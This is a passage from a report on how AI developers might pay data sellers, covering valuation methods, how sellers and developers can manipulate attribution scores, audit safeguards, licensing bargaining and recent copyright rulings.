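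Participants can also cheat during the valuation itself, as *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) showed. The coordinator does not hold the data, so it values them by asking participants to retrain on various combinations of their datasets. To find the leave-one-out value of one block of a hospital's records, for example, it compares the full model with one trained without that block. The hospital still supplies its other blocks for the second model. If the hospital corrupts them, that model performs badly and the missing block looks more valuable than it is.

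A participant that chose when to supply better or worse data than agreed raised its Shapley value by up to 210 percent and its leave-one-out value by four orders of magnitude. The second increase is probably so large partly because honest leave-one-out values are often close to zero. The attack works on all the standard semivalues. Zheng and colleagues propose a replacement, Truth-Shapley, under which a participant does best by reporting honestly. A developer that has licensed and received the files can prevent the attack more simply by doing the retraining itself.

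*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) defends influence scores with a guaranteed limit on how far a score can move when the training data shifts slightly. The limit depends on an example's self-influence, which is its effect on the model's prediction of that same example. Self-influence also serves to flag anomalies, which is a problem for payment because an honest seller's most original work may look anomalous too.

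### Penalising similarity

Agarwal and colleagues discourage copying by reducing a seller's payment when its data resembles other entries:

payment = Shapley value × exp(−λ × total similarity to the other entries)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, two honest sellers of identical data each get 1/(2e) of the $900,000, or about $166,000. If A enters a copy, the three entries get 1/(3e²) each. A's total falls to about $81,000, so copying no longer pays.

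But the penalty has already cut the payments to two honest sellers by 63 percent. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the market cannot tell who is behind each entry, no rule can both pay out the full amount and make copying unprofitable.

The share of the value that sellers must lose to make copying pointless grows quickly with the number of identical entries. If a rule pays identical entries equally, a seller who copies one of two entries then holds two of three, and those two must earn no more than the one did. The same limit applies to every further copy, so each new entry must cut the payment per entry by at least half. A single entry can earn at most the full value, two can earn half each, three a quarter each, and ten 1/512 each. Ten newspapers that honestly hold the same news agency reports would share less than 2 percent of the reports' value. The developer would keep the rest,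 which gives it a reason to describe as much data as possible as similar.

Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, object that the penalty also falls on naturally correlated data and does not stop a seller willing to lose money to hurt a rival. In the $900,000 example, A's copy cuts A's own payment by about half, but it cuts B's by three quarters, from $166,000 to $41,000. If A and B compete for readers, A might consider the loss worthwhile.

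Falconer and colleagues propose a different rule for forecasting markets, such as one in which wind farms sell their output figures to a neighbour. The rule pays a seller for the direct effect of its data on the forecast, not for correlation with other data that has an effect. In the linear models they study, a slightly noisy copy has no direct effect, so it earns nothing and leaves everyone else's payment unchanged. The rule can be unreliable when the sellers' data is strongly correlated and there are few observations. It also needs each seller to supply a separate input to the model, which text archives do not, so applying it to language models would take a new idea.

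**Volume-based values** treat each item as a point in space and measure how widely a dataset spreads, without comparing sellers in pairs. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) explains that copies add no diversity because they land on points the dataset already covers. The method needs neither a trained model nor a test set. However, *OpenDataVal* (2023) notes that it ignores labels (the correct answers attached to the examples), a common reason for its poor results in practice. A seller could presumably score well with varied but meaningless data. Burnat and Davidson add that the method does not address splitting or paraphrasing.

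### Changing the weights

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposed the Banzhaf value as protection against noisy measurements, but it also resists copying. When archives are identical, each adds value only if it arrives before all the others, a case the Banzhaf formula weights at 1/2 with two entries and 1/4 with three. If A enters a copy as the third archive, A's original and copy earn 1/4 each, so A's total stays at 1/2. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that one copy leaves a seller's total unchanged whenever data has diminishing returns and copies add nothing. For identical archives, Banzhaf values halve with each new entry, and any slower decline would let a seller gain by copying.

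The translation example gives the same numbers. A earns half whether it uses one name or two, but three names would reduce its total to 3/8.

B still loses, because its payment drops from a half to a quarter. The payments for the three entries add up to only three quarters of the money. If the developer scales them up to pay out the full $900,000, each entry gets a third and A again gets two thirds. A contract that specifies "Banzhaf shares" without stating whether they are scaled could be safe or exploitable.

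Banzhaf values also reward firms that sell only copied data. Suppose A is the only seller, and a second firm copies A's archive and offers the copy for sale. Each firm then has a Banzhaf value of half the total, whereas A previously had all of it. Under leave-one-out, neither firm earns anything.

*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) addresses copying by counting only the orders in which originals arrive before copies. The creators keep the value of the original dataset however many times it is repackaged, and a repackager gets only the value its additions contribute. This works if the developer knows who was first. The developer can't rely on claimed publication dates, because a copier can lie about them.

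### Paying by item

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* stops the shell-company attack by calculating a Shapley value for each item and adding up the values of each owner's items. Its main requirement, called faithfulness, is that a group's value not depend on how the other owners group their data. The paper proves that adding up item values is the only rule that satisfies faithfulness and suitable versions of Shapley's four axioms.

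To test the rule, the researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They then split Google's and Sprite's images into two groups each, as if the two brands had set up subsidiaries. Under the 2024 royalty-share formula, the split raised Google's and Sprite's shares above Vodafone's for generated images of Vodafone's logo. Under the new rule, the shares stayed stable.

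Under this rule, splitting into several companies does not change a seller's payment, but the rule does not always reduce that payment. If the three files in the translation example are the items, A gets $600,000 whether it registers one company or two. If A cut its texts into two files that the developer needs together, there would be four items, three of them A's, and A would collect $675,000. The developer therefore has to define what counts as one item and apply that definition to every seller.

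Valuing every item also takes a lot of computing. Even with the paper's fast method, a million documents would normally take over a million training runs. Adding up scores from the single-run Shapley method would be much more practical, and the number of names a seller uses would no longer matter.

Neither approach stops copying. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* suggests removing duplicates beforehand and describes a general defence against copying as an open problem.

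### Paying clusters of similar data

Burnat and Davidson's defence is to pay for groups of similar items before deciding which seller gets the money. They call the results *quotient semivalues*. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compare the items and link those that appear to be copies or variants, using file fingerprints, measures of similarity or records of origin.
2. Treat each set of linked items as one cluster.
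3. Replace the cluster with a standard version, so that ten copies of an article count as one.
4. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, of each cluster.
5. Divide each cluster's payment among the names that contributed to it.

In the synthetic test with eight sellers, this cut the gain from copying under false names from 1.74 to 0.96, slightly less than honest sellers get. It worked equally well against slightly altered copies.

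Dividing a cluster's payment equally among its accounts can undo the protection that clustering provides. If A and B honestly hold the same archive, they fall into one cluster and A receives half the payment, but A can raise its share to two thirds by submitting a copy under a second account. It is impossible to tell from the submissions alone whether two identical accounts belong to one owner or two. Clustering therefore works better against sellers who copy their own unique material than against those who copy material a rival also has.

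The threshold for calling two items similar also affects how much a seller can gain by cheating. Burnat and Davidson tested this with four sellers who each held 50 film reviews, one of whom submitted altered copies under false names. A program converted each review to a list of numbers and compared the lists' directions, with a similarity of 1 meaning the directions were identical. The gain is the cheating seller's payment as a multiple of what it would have received honestly.

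| Similarity needed to link two reviews | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 0.70 | 1.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 0.78 to 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 0.95 | 1.92 |
| No clustering | 1.90 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.95, the system misses the altered copies. At 0.50, it links reviews by different sellers, and chains of these links put unrelated sellers in the same cluster. The cheating seller then collects several shares of a payment that belongs partly to other people. The workable range also depends on the material. A threshold of 0.95 worked for one set of photographs but failed for news articles. Burnat and Davidson's method for estimating the range in advance correctly predicted the results for another set of photographs, but it assumes a particular kind of alteration.

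Wrong links do more damage than missing ones. In a separate test, clustering with 40 percent of the true links missing allowed a gain of 1.13. When the system instead linked 40 percent of the unrelated pairs it compared, the gain was 2.46, compared with 1.71 with no defence. Equal division among names caused part of this gain. With wrong links at 20 percent, dividing by the number of distinct items instead reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

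If the threshold for treating similar works as duplicates is too loose, honest sellers can lose money. Two local newspapers that each sent a reporter to the same match could end up sharing one payment. A tighter threshold protects them but lets more paraphrases count as separate works. Because a language model can write a paraphrase in seconds, the range of thresholds that avoids both problems may be narrow for ordinary news.

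These tests used small datasets and simple classifiers, and they covered only payments. If a developer pays by cluster but trains on everything it receives, repeated articles would still have extra influence on its model.

### Splits that leave no trace

Clustering does not stop a seller from inflating its payment by dividing its archive into parts with no overlap. In the eight-seller test, a three-way split multiplied the payment by 1.60 without any defence and by 1.61 with clustering. The parts look no more alike than archives from unrelated sellers, so clustering cannot detect the split. Loosening the threshold to 0.85 raised the multiplier to 1.84 because it merged honest sellers. Only a version given the true owner of each item brought the multiplier down to 1.00.

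A developer that pays by seller therefore needs evidence from outside the data, such as company ownership, bank accounts, licence records and the identity checks that banks use, to tell whether its sellers are separate parties. The computer scientist John Douceur argued in 2002 that a distributed system needs a trusted authority, or a scarce resource that each identity must use up, to prevent one party from posing as many. A developer that signs contracts with registered companies can verify identities more easily than an open marketplace where anyone can upload files, but thorough checks cost money and require sellers to give up some privacy.

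Burnat and Davidson suggest combining clusters with payment by item. The developer would first merge copies, then value each cluster and add up the values of each owner's clusters. If no cluster has more than one owner, splitting an archive among several names does not change the total payment, so the developer does not need to know who is behind those names. Clusters with several owners would still need a separate rule, and if most of the data is original, the developer would have to value a very large number of clusters.

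Identity checks also don't help when a split is real, because no one is lying about who owns the data. In the translation example, A could sell its index to an independent company. Each of the three owners would then be entitled to $300,000 under the Shapley value, and A could charge the company most of its share for the index. B would lose $150,000.

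## How developers can lower the contribution that is measured

A developer that pays by score saves money when the scores are low, and it has more ways to influence them than any seller does. It trains the model, and it often picks the utility function, the list of data eligible for payment and the attribution method. It can usually give an ordinary technical reason for these choices, so a seller would struggle to prove bad faith.

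The crudest approach would be to invent the scores. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) point out that, for simple classifiers, an auditor who can submit test examples could detect this, because genuine influence scores follow a formula that invented ones would break. Training a different model to change the scores is much harder to detect. The researchers trained image classifiers that gave chosen training examples more influence than an honestly trained model would. They targeted 50 random examples on each of three datasets, one at a time, and moved 64 to 88 percent of them to the top of the ranking while losing no more than 3 percentage points of accuracy. But these were linear models, and the attackers knew exactly how the scores would be calculated.

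### Why a well-learned book can earn less

Yu and colleagues found that gradient-based methods tend to give a document a lower score the better the model has learned it. A developer might therefore lower the scores of the books it pays for by training the model on them more, and raise the scores of free text by making the model worse at predicting it.

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, tested whether a developer could benefit from this. In their set-up at Dartmouth College, an independent attributor holds the authentic data, chooses the attribution method and examines the model that customers use. The developer does not know the method, gets no feedback from it and controls only the training that follows the main run. It can fine-tune the model on the authors' books and make the model "unlearn" books that it does not have to pay for, by training the model to predict them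 less well.

They used NanoGPT, a small language model with about 11 million weights that predicts one character at a time, and trained it on 20 popular public-domain books. They treated five books as free and the other 15 as works whose authors must be paid, and repeated this with five different splits. The model then continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the attributor divided the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. The developer kept the share assigned to the free books.

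The table shows how much of each dollar the authors received under TRAK and LoGra, two methods that compare compressed gradients. It also shows how often the model correctly predicted the next character of their text, and how often a language model judge matched a continuation to the right book.

| Further training | Paid under TRAK | Paid under LoGra | Prediction accuracy | Judge's matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
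| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 0.681 | 0.674 |
| Fine-tuning on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 0.605 | 0.824 |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 0.580 | 0.792 |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 0.484 | 0.821 |

The starting figure of 72 cents is about what one would expect, since three quarters of the passages came from the authors' books. After the stronger unlearning, the worst-hit author's payment under TRAK fell from 13 cents to 1 cent.

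### What a larger test would have to show

The experiment is good evidence that gradient-based payments can fall while a model's output still resembles the authors' books, but much weaker evidence that a company could profit from this. Every version of the unlearning made the model worse at predicting the authors' own text, and the version that saved the most also worsened it the most. Suppose a developer puts 5 percent of its revenue into the payment pool. Cutting the authors' share from 72 to 26 cents of each dollar in the pool would save the developer 2.3 percent of revenue, and a model that much worse could easily lose it more than that in sales. Under LoGra, the stronger unlearning saved only one cent more than the mild version, and accuracy fell by almost a tenth.

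The judge's scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o had to choose which of the 20 books each continuation sounded like, and a model that had partly memorised the books would do well. Keating and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model fit its training text too closely. The ability to imitate a book such as *Moby-Dick* is also only a small part of what a developer might want from a large archive.

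The researchers plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For the result to matter commercially, those models would have to stay as accurate as before on the authors' text and on general benchmarks. The researchers would also need to repeat the whole process, including the later training, without the authors' books, to check that the books' true contribution had not fallen along with the scores. Human readers could judge the style.

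The tests should also cover attribution methods that Keating and colleagues did not try. TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, which ought to remove much of the advantage of badly learned text. In earlier experiments, however, the same scaling gave too much credit to very short texts. The log-odds loss function that improved attribution for repeated facts might also help.

### Choosing the test, the method and the eligible data

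A developer can also lower a seller's score without changing the model. Diehl and Wilson prove that whoever calculates Shapley values can search a short list of defensible utility functions for the one that most favours a chosen group. The search adds little computation, because the models are already trained and only need scoring again. Some of the choices are easy to miss, such as the software package OpenDataVal ignoring sets of fewer than five examples unless the user changes the setting.

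In their work on the choice of utility function, Tamine and colleagues compared Shapley rankings under two standard measures for classifiers, accuracy and the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on one medical dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where records that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other. Banzhaf values were more stable than Shapley values on most of the datasets, with a correlation of 0.87 on the credit data, but less stable on one.

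The choice of benchmark could matter as much for language models. A company building a fiction-writing tool could price novels using tests like Norway's, in which novels had a negative value, and defend those tests as standard.

Attribution methods also disagree about which documents matter. In data used to teach models to follow instructions, Schoenegger and Roth found that keyword methods often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, while methods based on gradients or text comparison were more likely to match documents with a similar structure or type of answer. Since the pattern of disagreement hardly varies between models, a developer could probably use a small one to find out which kind of method favours its own data, then propose that method in negotiations.

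Payment also depends on which data is eligible, because free data competes with licensed data for credit. Suppose a contract pays for the 1,000 highest-scoring passages, 700 of which are licensed. The developer then adds a free paraphrase of each licensed passage. If all 1,700 passages score about equally, only about 410 of the top 1,000 will be licensed.

### Replacing licensed text with synthetic text

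A developer could go further and train only on the paraphrases. *Synthetic* text, meaning text written by a model, can keep most of what was useful in an existing document when it is based on one.

Text generated from a document can teach a model more than the document itself does. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model come up with ways to study a document, such as making a timeline or linking its facts to related knowledge, and use each one to write new training text. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on different versions of a set of Wikipedia articles and tested it on 3,449 obscure questions about them. The model answered 16 percent correctly after training on the original articles, 26 percent after training on paraphrases and 66 percent with Active Reading. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted models to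 learn facts more reliably, and nothing suggests they were trying to avoid paying anyone. But a developer could use the same technique on a licensed archive and then leave the archive out of the training set.

Synthetic text can also combine many sources. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and two universities, describes 686,000 textbooks that a model assembled from related documents. In tests on Llama 3 8B, these textbooks were better training data than natural books. Even a developer that wanted to pay the original authors would have to decide how to divide the credit for each textbook.

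If the originals are absent from the training set, removing them changes nothing, so a contract that pays for their direct contribution pays zero. Attribution can credit a synthetic passage, but it cannot establish where that passage came from. Chang and Zhu (2026) give a simple argument for this in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*. If one developer generates a passage from archive A, another generates the identical passage from archive B, and their training is otherwise the same, any attribution method will give both the same answer, although they owe money to different people. Only a record made when the passage was generated can establish which archive it came from.

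Chang and Zhu recommend recording the source, the versions of the generator and prompt, the filters, and the training runs that used the data. But their own pipeline, which produces synthetic Japanese speech about patient care, did not record exactly which version of each generator it used.

Without such records, rewriting makes it hard for an owner to show that a developer used its work. Standard detection tests rely on training text being more predictable to a model than similar text outside its training data. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles and ran one such test. It ranked a training article above an unseen one 100 percent of the time. When they trained the model on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, the rate fell to 54 percent, where guessing would give 50.

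They also propose a partial remedy. The owner has a language model rewrite the openings of its texts in 23 different styles, and checks which styles the suspect model continues most confidently. The owner then refines the best match, uses it to rewrite both its own texts and a set that the developer could not have used, and runs the usual test on the two sets. This consistently restored the signal in models from three families. But the owner needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, which a developer can withhold. Proof that a developer used an archive also doesn't show how much the archive was worth.

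Tracing a synthetic text back to the model that produced it is unreliable too. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) identified the generator of financial-risk passages 98.7 percent of the time, but only 53.1 percent of the time after paraphrasing and 29 percent after a change of style. Armstrong could still distinguish generated text from human text almost perfectly. An auditor might therefore establish that a training set is synthetic without learning whose work it derives from.

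Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose that courts shift the burden of proof. If a court finds that a developer infringed copyright in training a model, it would presume that later models derived mainly from that model's output are tainted as well. Their developers could rebut this by documenting an independent, lawful source. The law professor Mark Lemley has objected to such rules in intellectual property generally, arguing that they can penalise useful products that copy nothing protected. The proposal also depends on a finding of infringement, so it would not help a seller whose work the developer had licensed.

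Developers can also point out that copyright protects an author's expression but leaves the facts free for anyone to use. A seller that supplies files under contract can address this by requiring payment for any text the developer generates from them, provided the developer has to keep records of that text.

### Safeguards

**Fixing the method in advance** would limit the developer's ability to choose a method because it gives a low measured contribution. The contract would have to specify the attribution method, its settings, the benchmarks and the eligible data. Diehl and Wilson suggest that industry agreements or regulators could narrow the acceptable choices. But the developer in the Dartmouth experiment did not know which method the attributor would use, so fixing the method would not have stopped it. A contract lasting several years could also tie both sides to a method that researchers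 later show to be poor.

**Averaging several methods** makes it harder to lower a payment by exploiting a weakness in one method. In the strongest Dartmouth case, the authors would have received 43 cents instead of 26 if the payment had been based on an average of TRAK and LoGra. That is still far below 72 cents, because both methods compare gradients and both scores fell. Schoenegger and Roth's results support combining methods of different kinds, but someone still has to choose the methods and their weights. An average of scores that measure different things also has no clear meaning as a share of value.

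An independent auditor with access to checkpoints and data logs could look for false records. Under a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them, and the auditor repeats some of the steps and checks whether the results match. An auditor who replays a random 1 percent of steps would miss a single altered step 99 percent of the time, but would miss all of 300 altered steps only about 5 percent of the time. A developer would probably have to alter many steps to shift payments, so spot checks could work well if the replay itself is reliable.

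That is difficult to guarantee. *SciCheck* (2026) cites work showing that a cheat can forge a proof-of-learning log that passes the check, and that doing so costs less than honest training. Exact replay would make forgery harder, but different chips add numbers in different orders, and because computers round after each addition, the order can change the last digits. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order on every machine, so anyone can repeat any training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. They also published the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, which no leading commercial developer does.

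Auditing with less disclosure is possible, at least on small models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's system produce a signed record of every training step, which an outsider can use to check whether a given text was in the training data. On a model with 2 billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19 percent. The method works only if the developer cannot tamper with a piece of software running on its own machines. Because the record identifies exact text, a developer could train on a paraphrase of an archive and the record would correctly show that the archive itself was absent.

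Even a perfect log would not prevent the manipulation in the Dartmouth experiment, where the developer followed the rules. But it would make the most effective version harder to excuse, because an auditor could ask why a company was training its model to forget public-domain novels. Fine-tuning on licensed books would look normal, but by itself it cost the authors only 7 cents under TRAK and 5 under LoGra. The auditor could also score the model before and after the later training and investigate any sharp drop in an author's share.

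**Group-level payment** removes the incentive to shift credit to free data, because the developer pays the outside authors a fixed total and uses scores only to divide it among them. The parties still have to agree on the total, and the developer can still influence who gets what. In a separate demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained a model on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then targeted *Star Wars* alone. For one passage about Luke and the Death Star, George Lucas's payment under TRAK fell from 45 cents to 10. A developer could reduce the share of a publisher that was suing it in the same way, without changing the total it paid.

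## Bargaining when there are few buyers and many sellers

Even if nobody has manipulated the scores, a developer and a seller have to agree on a price. Suppose both accept that an archive adds $10 million to the developer's profits. The developer gains from a licence at any price below that, and a seller with no other use for the archive gains at any price above zero. The price they agree on depends mainly on their *outside options*, which are what each gets without a deal.

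### How outside options set the price

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this kind of problem. The parties choose the price that maximises the product of their gains:

(developer's profit with the licence − its outside option) × (seller's income from the licence − its outside option)

Nash's bargaining rule selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Nash proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. First, no other deal could make one side better off without making the other worse off. Second, two sides in identical positions gain equally. Third, changing the units used to measure one side's gains doesn't change the deal. Fourth, ruling out deals they wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change it either. When both sides care only about money, the product is largest when their gains are equal, so they split the benefit of the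 deal in half.

Suppose the developer has already scraped the archive and will train on it with or without a licence. The seller will sue if there is no licence. A lawsuit costs each side $1 million and gives the seller a 40 percent chance of winning $5 million, so the developer expects to lose $3 million and the seller expects to net $1 million. At a price of $p million, the developer gains 3 − p from signing and the seller gains p − 1. The product (3 − p)(p − 1) is largest when p is 2, so the price is $2 million.

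Then a court rules for the developer in a similar case. The seller now expects to gain nothing by suing, and the developer expects to spend only $0.5 million on lawyers. The product becomes (0.5 − p) × p, and the price falls to $0.25 million. The archive still adds $10 million, but this affects neither price because the developer gets that value whether or not it signs.

The same rule gives very different prices for the same archive in other situations. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

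| What happens without a deal | Developer gets | Seller gets | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer uses its scraped copy and the seller sues | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, after a ruling that favours developers | 9.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The seller sues, but also loses $2 million in search traffic | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| The developer has no copy and cannot get one | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The developer has no copy, but free data would add $9 million | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
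| The developer has no copy, and a rival offers the seller $4 million for exclusive rights | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| A court makes the developer retrain without the archive, at a cost of $50 million | −50 | 0 | 30 |

In the last case, the seller collects three times the value its archive contributes, because the developer is paying to keep a model it has already built.

The equal split of the joint gain is an assumption. A developer negotiating with hundreds of publishers can usually wait longer than a publisher that needs the money this year. If the seller gets a tenth of the joint gain in the first case, the price is $1.2 million instead of $2 million. If the developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the price is barely above the $1 million that the seller expects from suing.

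For a typical English-language website, the row with free data is probably the most realistic, since Fan and colleagues found no measurable drop in general performance when they left out every site that blocked AI crawlers. Medical sites were harder to replace.

When a company uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI model, a publisher that blocks the crawler also disappears from the search results and loses the readers who come from them. This threat may weaken over time, because a publisher that has already lost those readers to AI summaries has less to lose by refusing. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, diverted readers from the publishers they summarised.

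### What the courts have done to the price

Meta's attempt to license books for Llama is an unusually well-documented case of a buyer's outside option improving during negotiations. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Meta first downloaded the pirate library LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether such books were worth having, intending to license them if they were. It approached several major publishers, but some apparently ignored it and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, after escalating the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It then confirmed that LibGen held most of the works it could have licensed from certain publishers, and gave up on licensing.

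Besides buyer power, the ownership of rights was also an obstacle. The court found that publishers generally do not hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors hold it, and no organisation licensed those rights collectively, so even a willing publisher might have had no rights to sell.

Two judges of that court ruled on training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. If other courts follow his ruling on training, a developer can buy a copy of a book instead of negotiating a licence. Suppose a book costs $20 and the author earns $2 from the sale. The Nash price of a training licence that includes the file is then $11, however much the book improves the model.

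The second part of the ruling led to a much larger payment. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers have filed claims for about 91 percent of the books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, rejecting objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were scheduled for the week of November 23, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

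The settlement's $3,000 per book is a price for legal risk. For registered works, US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 each without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 each if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the total could be anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion. Neither these damages nor the settlement amount depends on what a book adds to a model, and the settlement sets the same figure for a bestseller as for an obscure manual. Because the settlement resolves claims about past copying and does not license future training, it is a poor guide to what a developer with lawfully bought copies would pay.

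In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but took a very different view of the law. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, and that the thirteen authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments. He thought the winning argument would probably be *market dilution*, in which a model trained on books helps people flood the market with competing books, but the authors offered almost no evidence of this. The ruling binds only those thirteen, so the many other authors whose books Meta used can still sue.

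Chhabria also rejected the authors' claim that Meta had harmed them by not paying for a licence. Every unlicensed use deprives an owner of a possible fee, so owners would always win on this point if the lost fee counted as harm. The price of a training licence therefore depends on other kinds of harm. Chhabria thought readers would still seek out famous authors, while generated text could crowd out ordinary romance and spy novels, gardening guides and news reports. If later courts agree, the owners with the strongest legal claims will be those whose work generated text can most easily replace in the market, and they may not be the owners whose work improves the model most.

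The legal position of some sellers improved on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. The material came from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It was the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

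It is unclear how much this helps a novelist or a newspaper. The court expressly said that the case did not concern generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* explains that the trial judge in the Ross case had also counted harm to a potential market for licensing Westlaw content as training data. Chhabria refused to count that kind of harm. Where courts do count it, every licence a developer signs could help future plaintiffs prove that a market exists, which gives developers a reason to avoid small deals or keep them quiet.

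As of late 2026, a seller's legal outside option depends on the court, how the developer got its copy, and how closely the developer's product competes with the seller's. Developers and sellers are pricing that uncertainty into their deals.

### Buyer power and original work

The price of an existing archive only determines who gets the money, but the price of new work also affects how much people create and how well. Dai and colleagues modeled this effect on new work mathematically, with one AI company buying from many creators.

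In this model, each creator's work is a noisy estimate of the best answer to a user's question. Part of the error is specific to the creator and shrinks with effort, and the rest comes from a trend or bias that creators share to different degrees. A creator is original if their work hardly depends on the shared trend. The company earns more when it can estimate the best answer more precisely from all the work it has bought.

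The company sets a price for each creator's effort, and each creator then decides how hard to work. Effort becomes more tiring as creators work harder, so the company must offer a higher price to get more of it. Because the company pays that higher price on all of a creator's effort, not only the extra part, it buys too little.

Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort is worth 1 to the company, and h units cost the creator h²/2. The creator works until the cost of one more unit, h, equals the price, so the company pays h per unit, or h² in total. One more unit therefore costs the company 2h. The company buys until this equals 1, the value of a unit, which gives h = 0.5. The best outcome for everyone together is h = 1, where the creator's own cost of another unit equals its value.

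| | Best joint outcome | One powerful buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit of effort | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effort | 1 | 0.5 |
| Company's profit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Creator's gain after the cost of effort | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total gain | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The company doubles its money on what it buys, and a quarter of the possible gain disappears.

Effort falls less among creators who all follow the same trend. Their work overlaps, so extra effort soon adds little, and even the best joint outcome involves little of it. In a large market of identical trend-followers, the value of more effort is inversely proportional to the square of the effort already made. The best level of effort, h, then satisfies h = A/h², where A is a constant, and the level resulting from the company's choice satisfies 2h = A/h². Effort therefore falls by a factor of the cube root of 2, to about 79 percent of the ideal level, compared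 with about 50 percent for original creators. Dai and colleagues call this difference the *originality penalty*.

The name is slightly misleading, because the company may well pay original creators a higher rate than the others. The penalty is that their effort falls further below the optimal level. An expert or premium publisher with other sources of income might then decide that selling to the company isn't worthwhile.

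In a second version, the model changes over time. Ordinary creators rely more on the AI system as it improves, so their work becomes more alike and worth less as training data. If the company pays everyone the same price, that price falls and original creators start to leave. Without them, the system's precision cannot exceed a fixed ceiling, however much of the remaining work it trains on. When all the constants in the formula are set to 1, this feedback lowers the ceiling from 1 to 0.62.

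The second result depends heavily on the single price. Dai and colleagues justify it by saying originality is hard to verify when a company buys in bulk, and acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the company could pay them separately. They also assume that the company considers only its immediate profit. A developer planning a series of models over ten years would have some reason to keep its best sources in business.

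The first result is more robust, since a single buyer facing rising costs will restrict its purchases in almost any model. The size of the effect is much less certain. Real developers compete with one another for data, which should raise prices, and most creators also earn money from readers, listeners or employers. In the model, creators have no reason to make any effort if a company can take everything for free, but people wrote novels long before AI training existed. The assumption that there is one right answer also suits medical information better than fiction. Nobody has yet tested the originality penalty against real contracts.

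Dai and colleagues show that an intermediary bargaining for all creators could in principle remove both problems, if it knew everything relevant about their work.

### When one sale lowers another seller's price

Overlap between archives affects prices even when all the work already exists. In a 2022 paper on personal data, the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied what happens when one person's data reveals something about others. According to Dai and colleagues' summary, each sale harms people who took no part in it, and people share too much. The next person's data is also worth less, because the buyer can already infer much of it.

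The two newspapers from the start of this report show how this works for archives. Either one alone adds 10 points, and together they add 11. Suppose a point is worth $1 million, neither paper has an outside option, and a failed negotiation cannot be reopened. The developer talks to newspaper A first.

1. Once A has signed, B adds only one point, so B's Nash price is $0.5 million.
2. If the talks with A fail, the developer can buy B's archive for $5 million and keep the other $5 million of its value.
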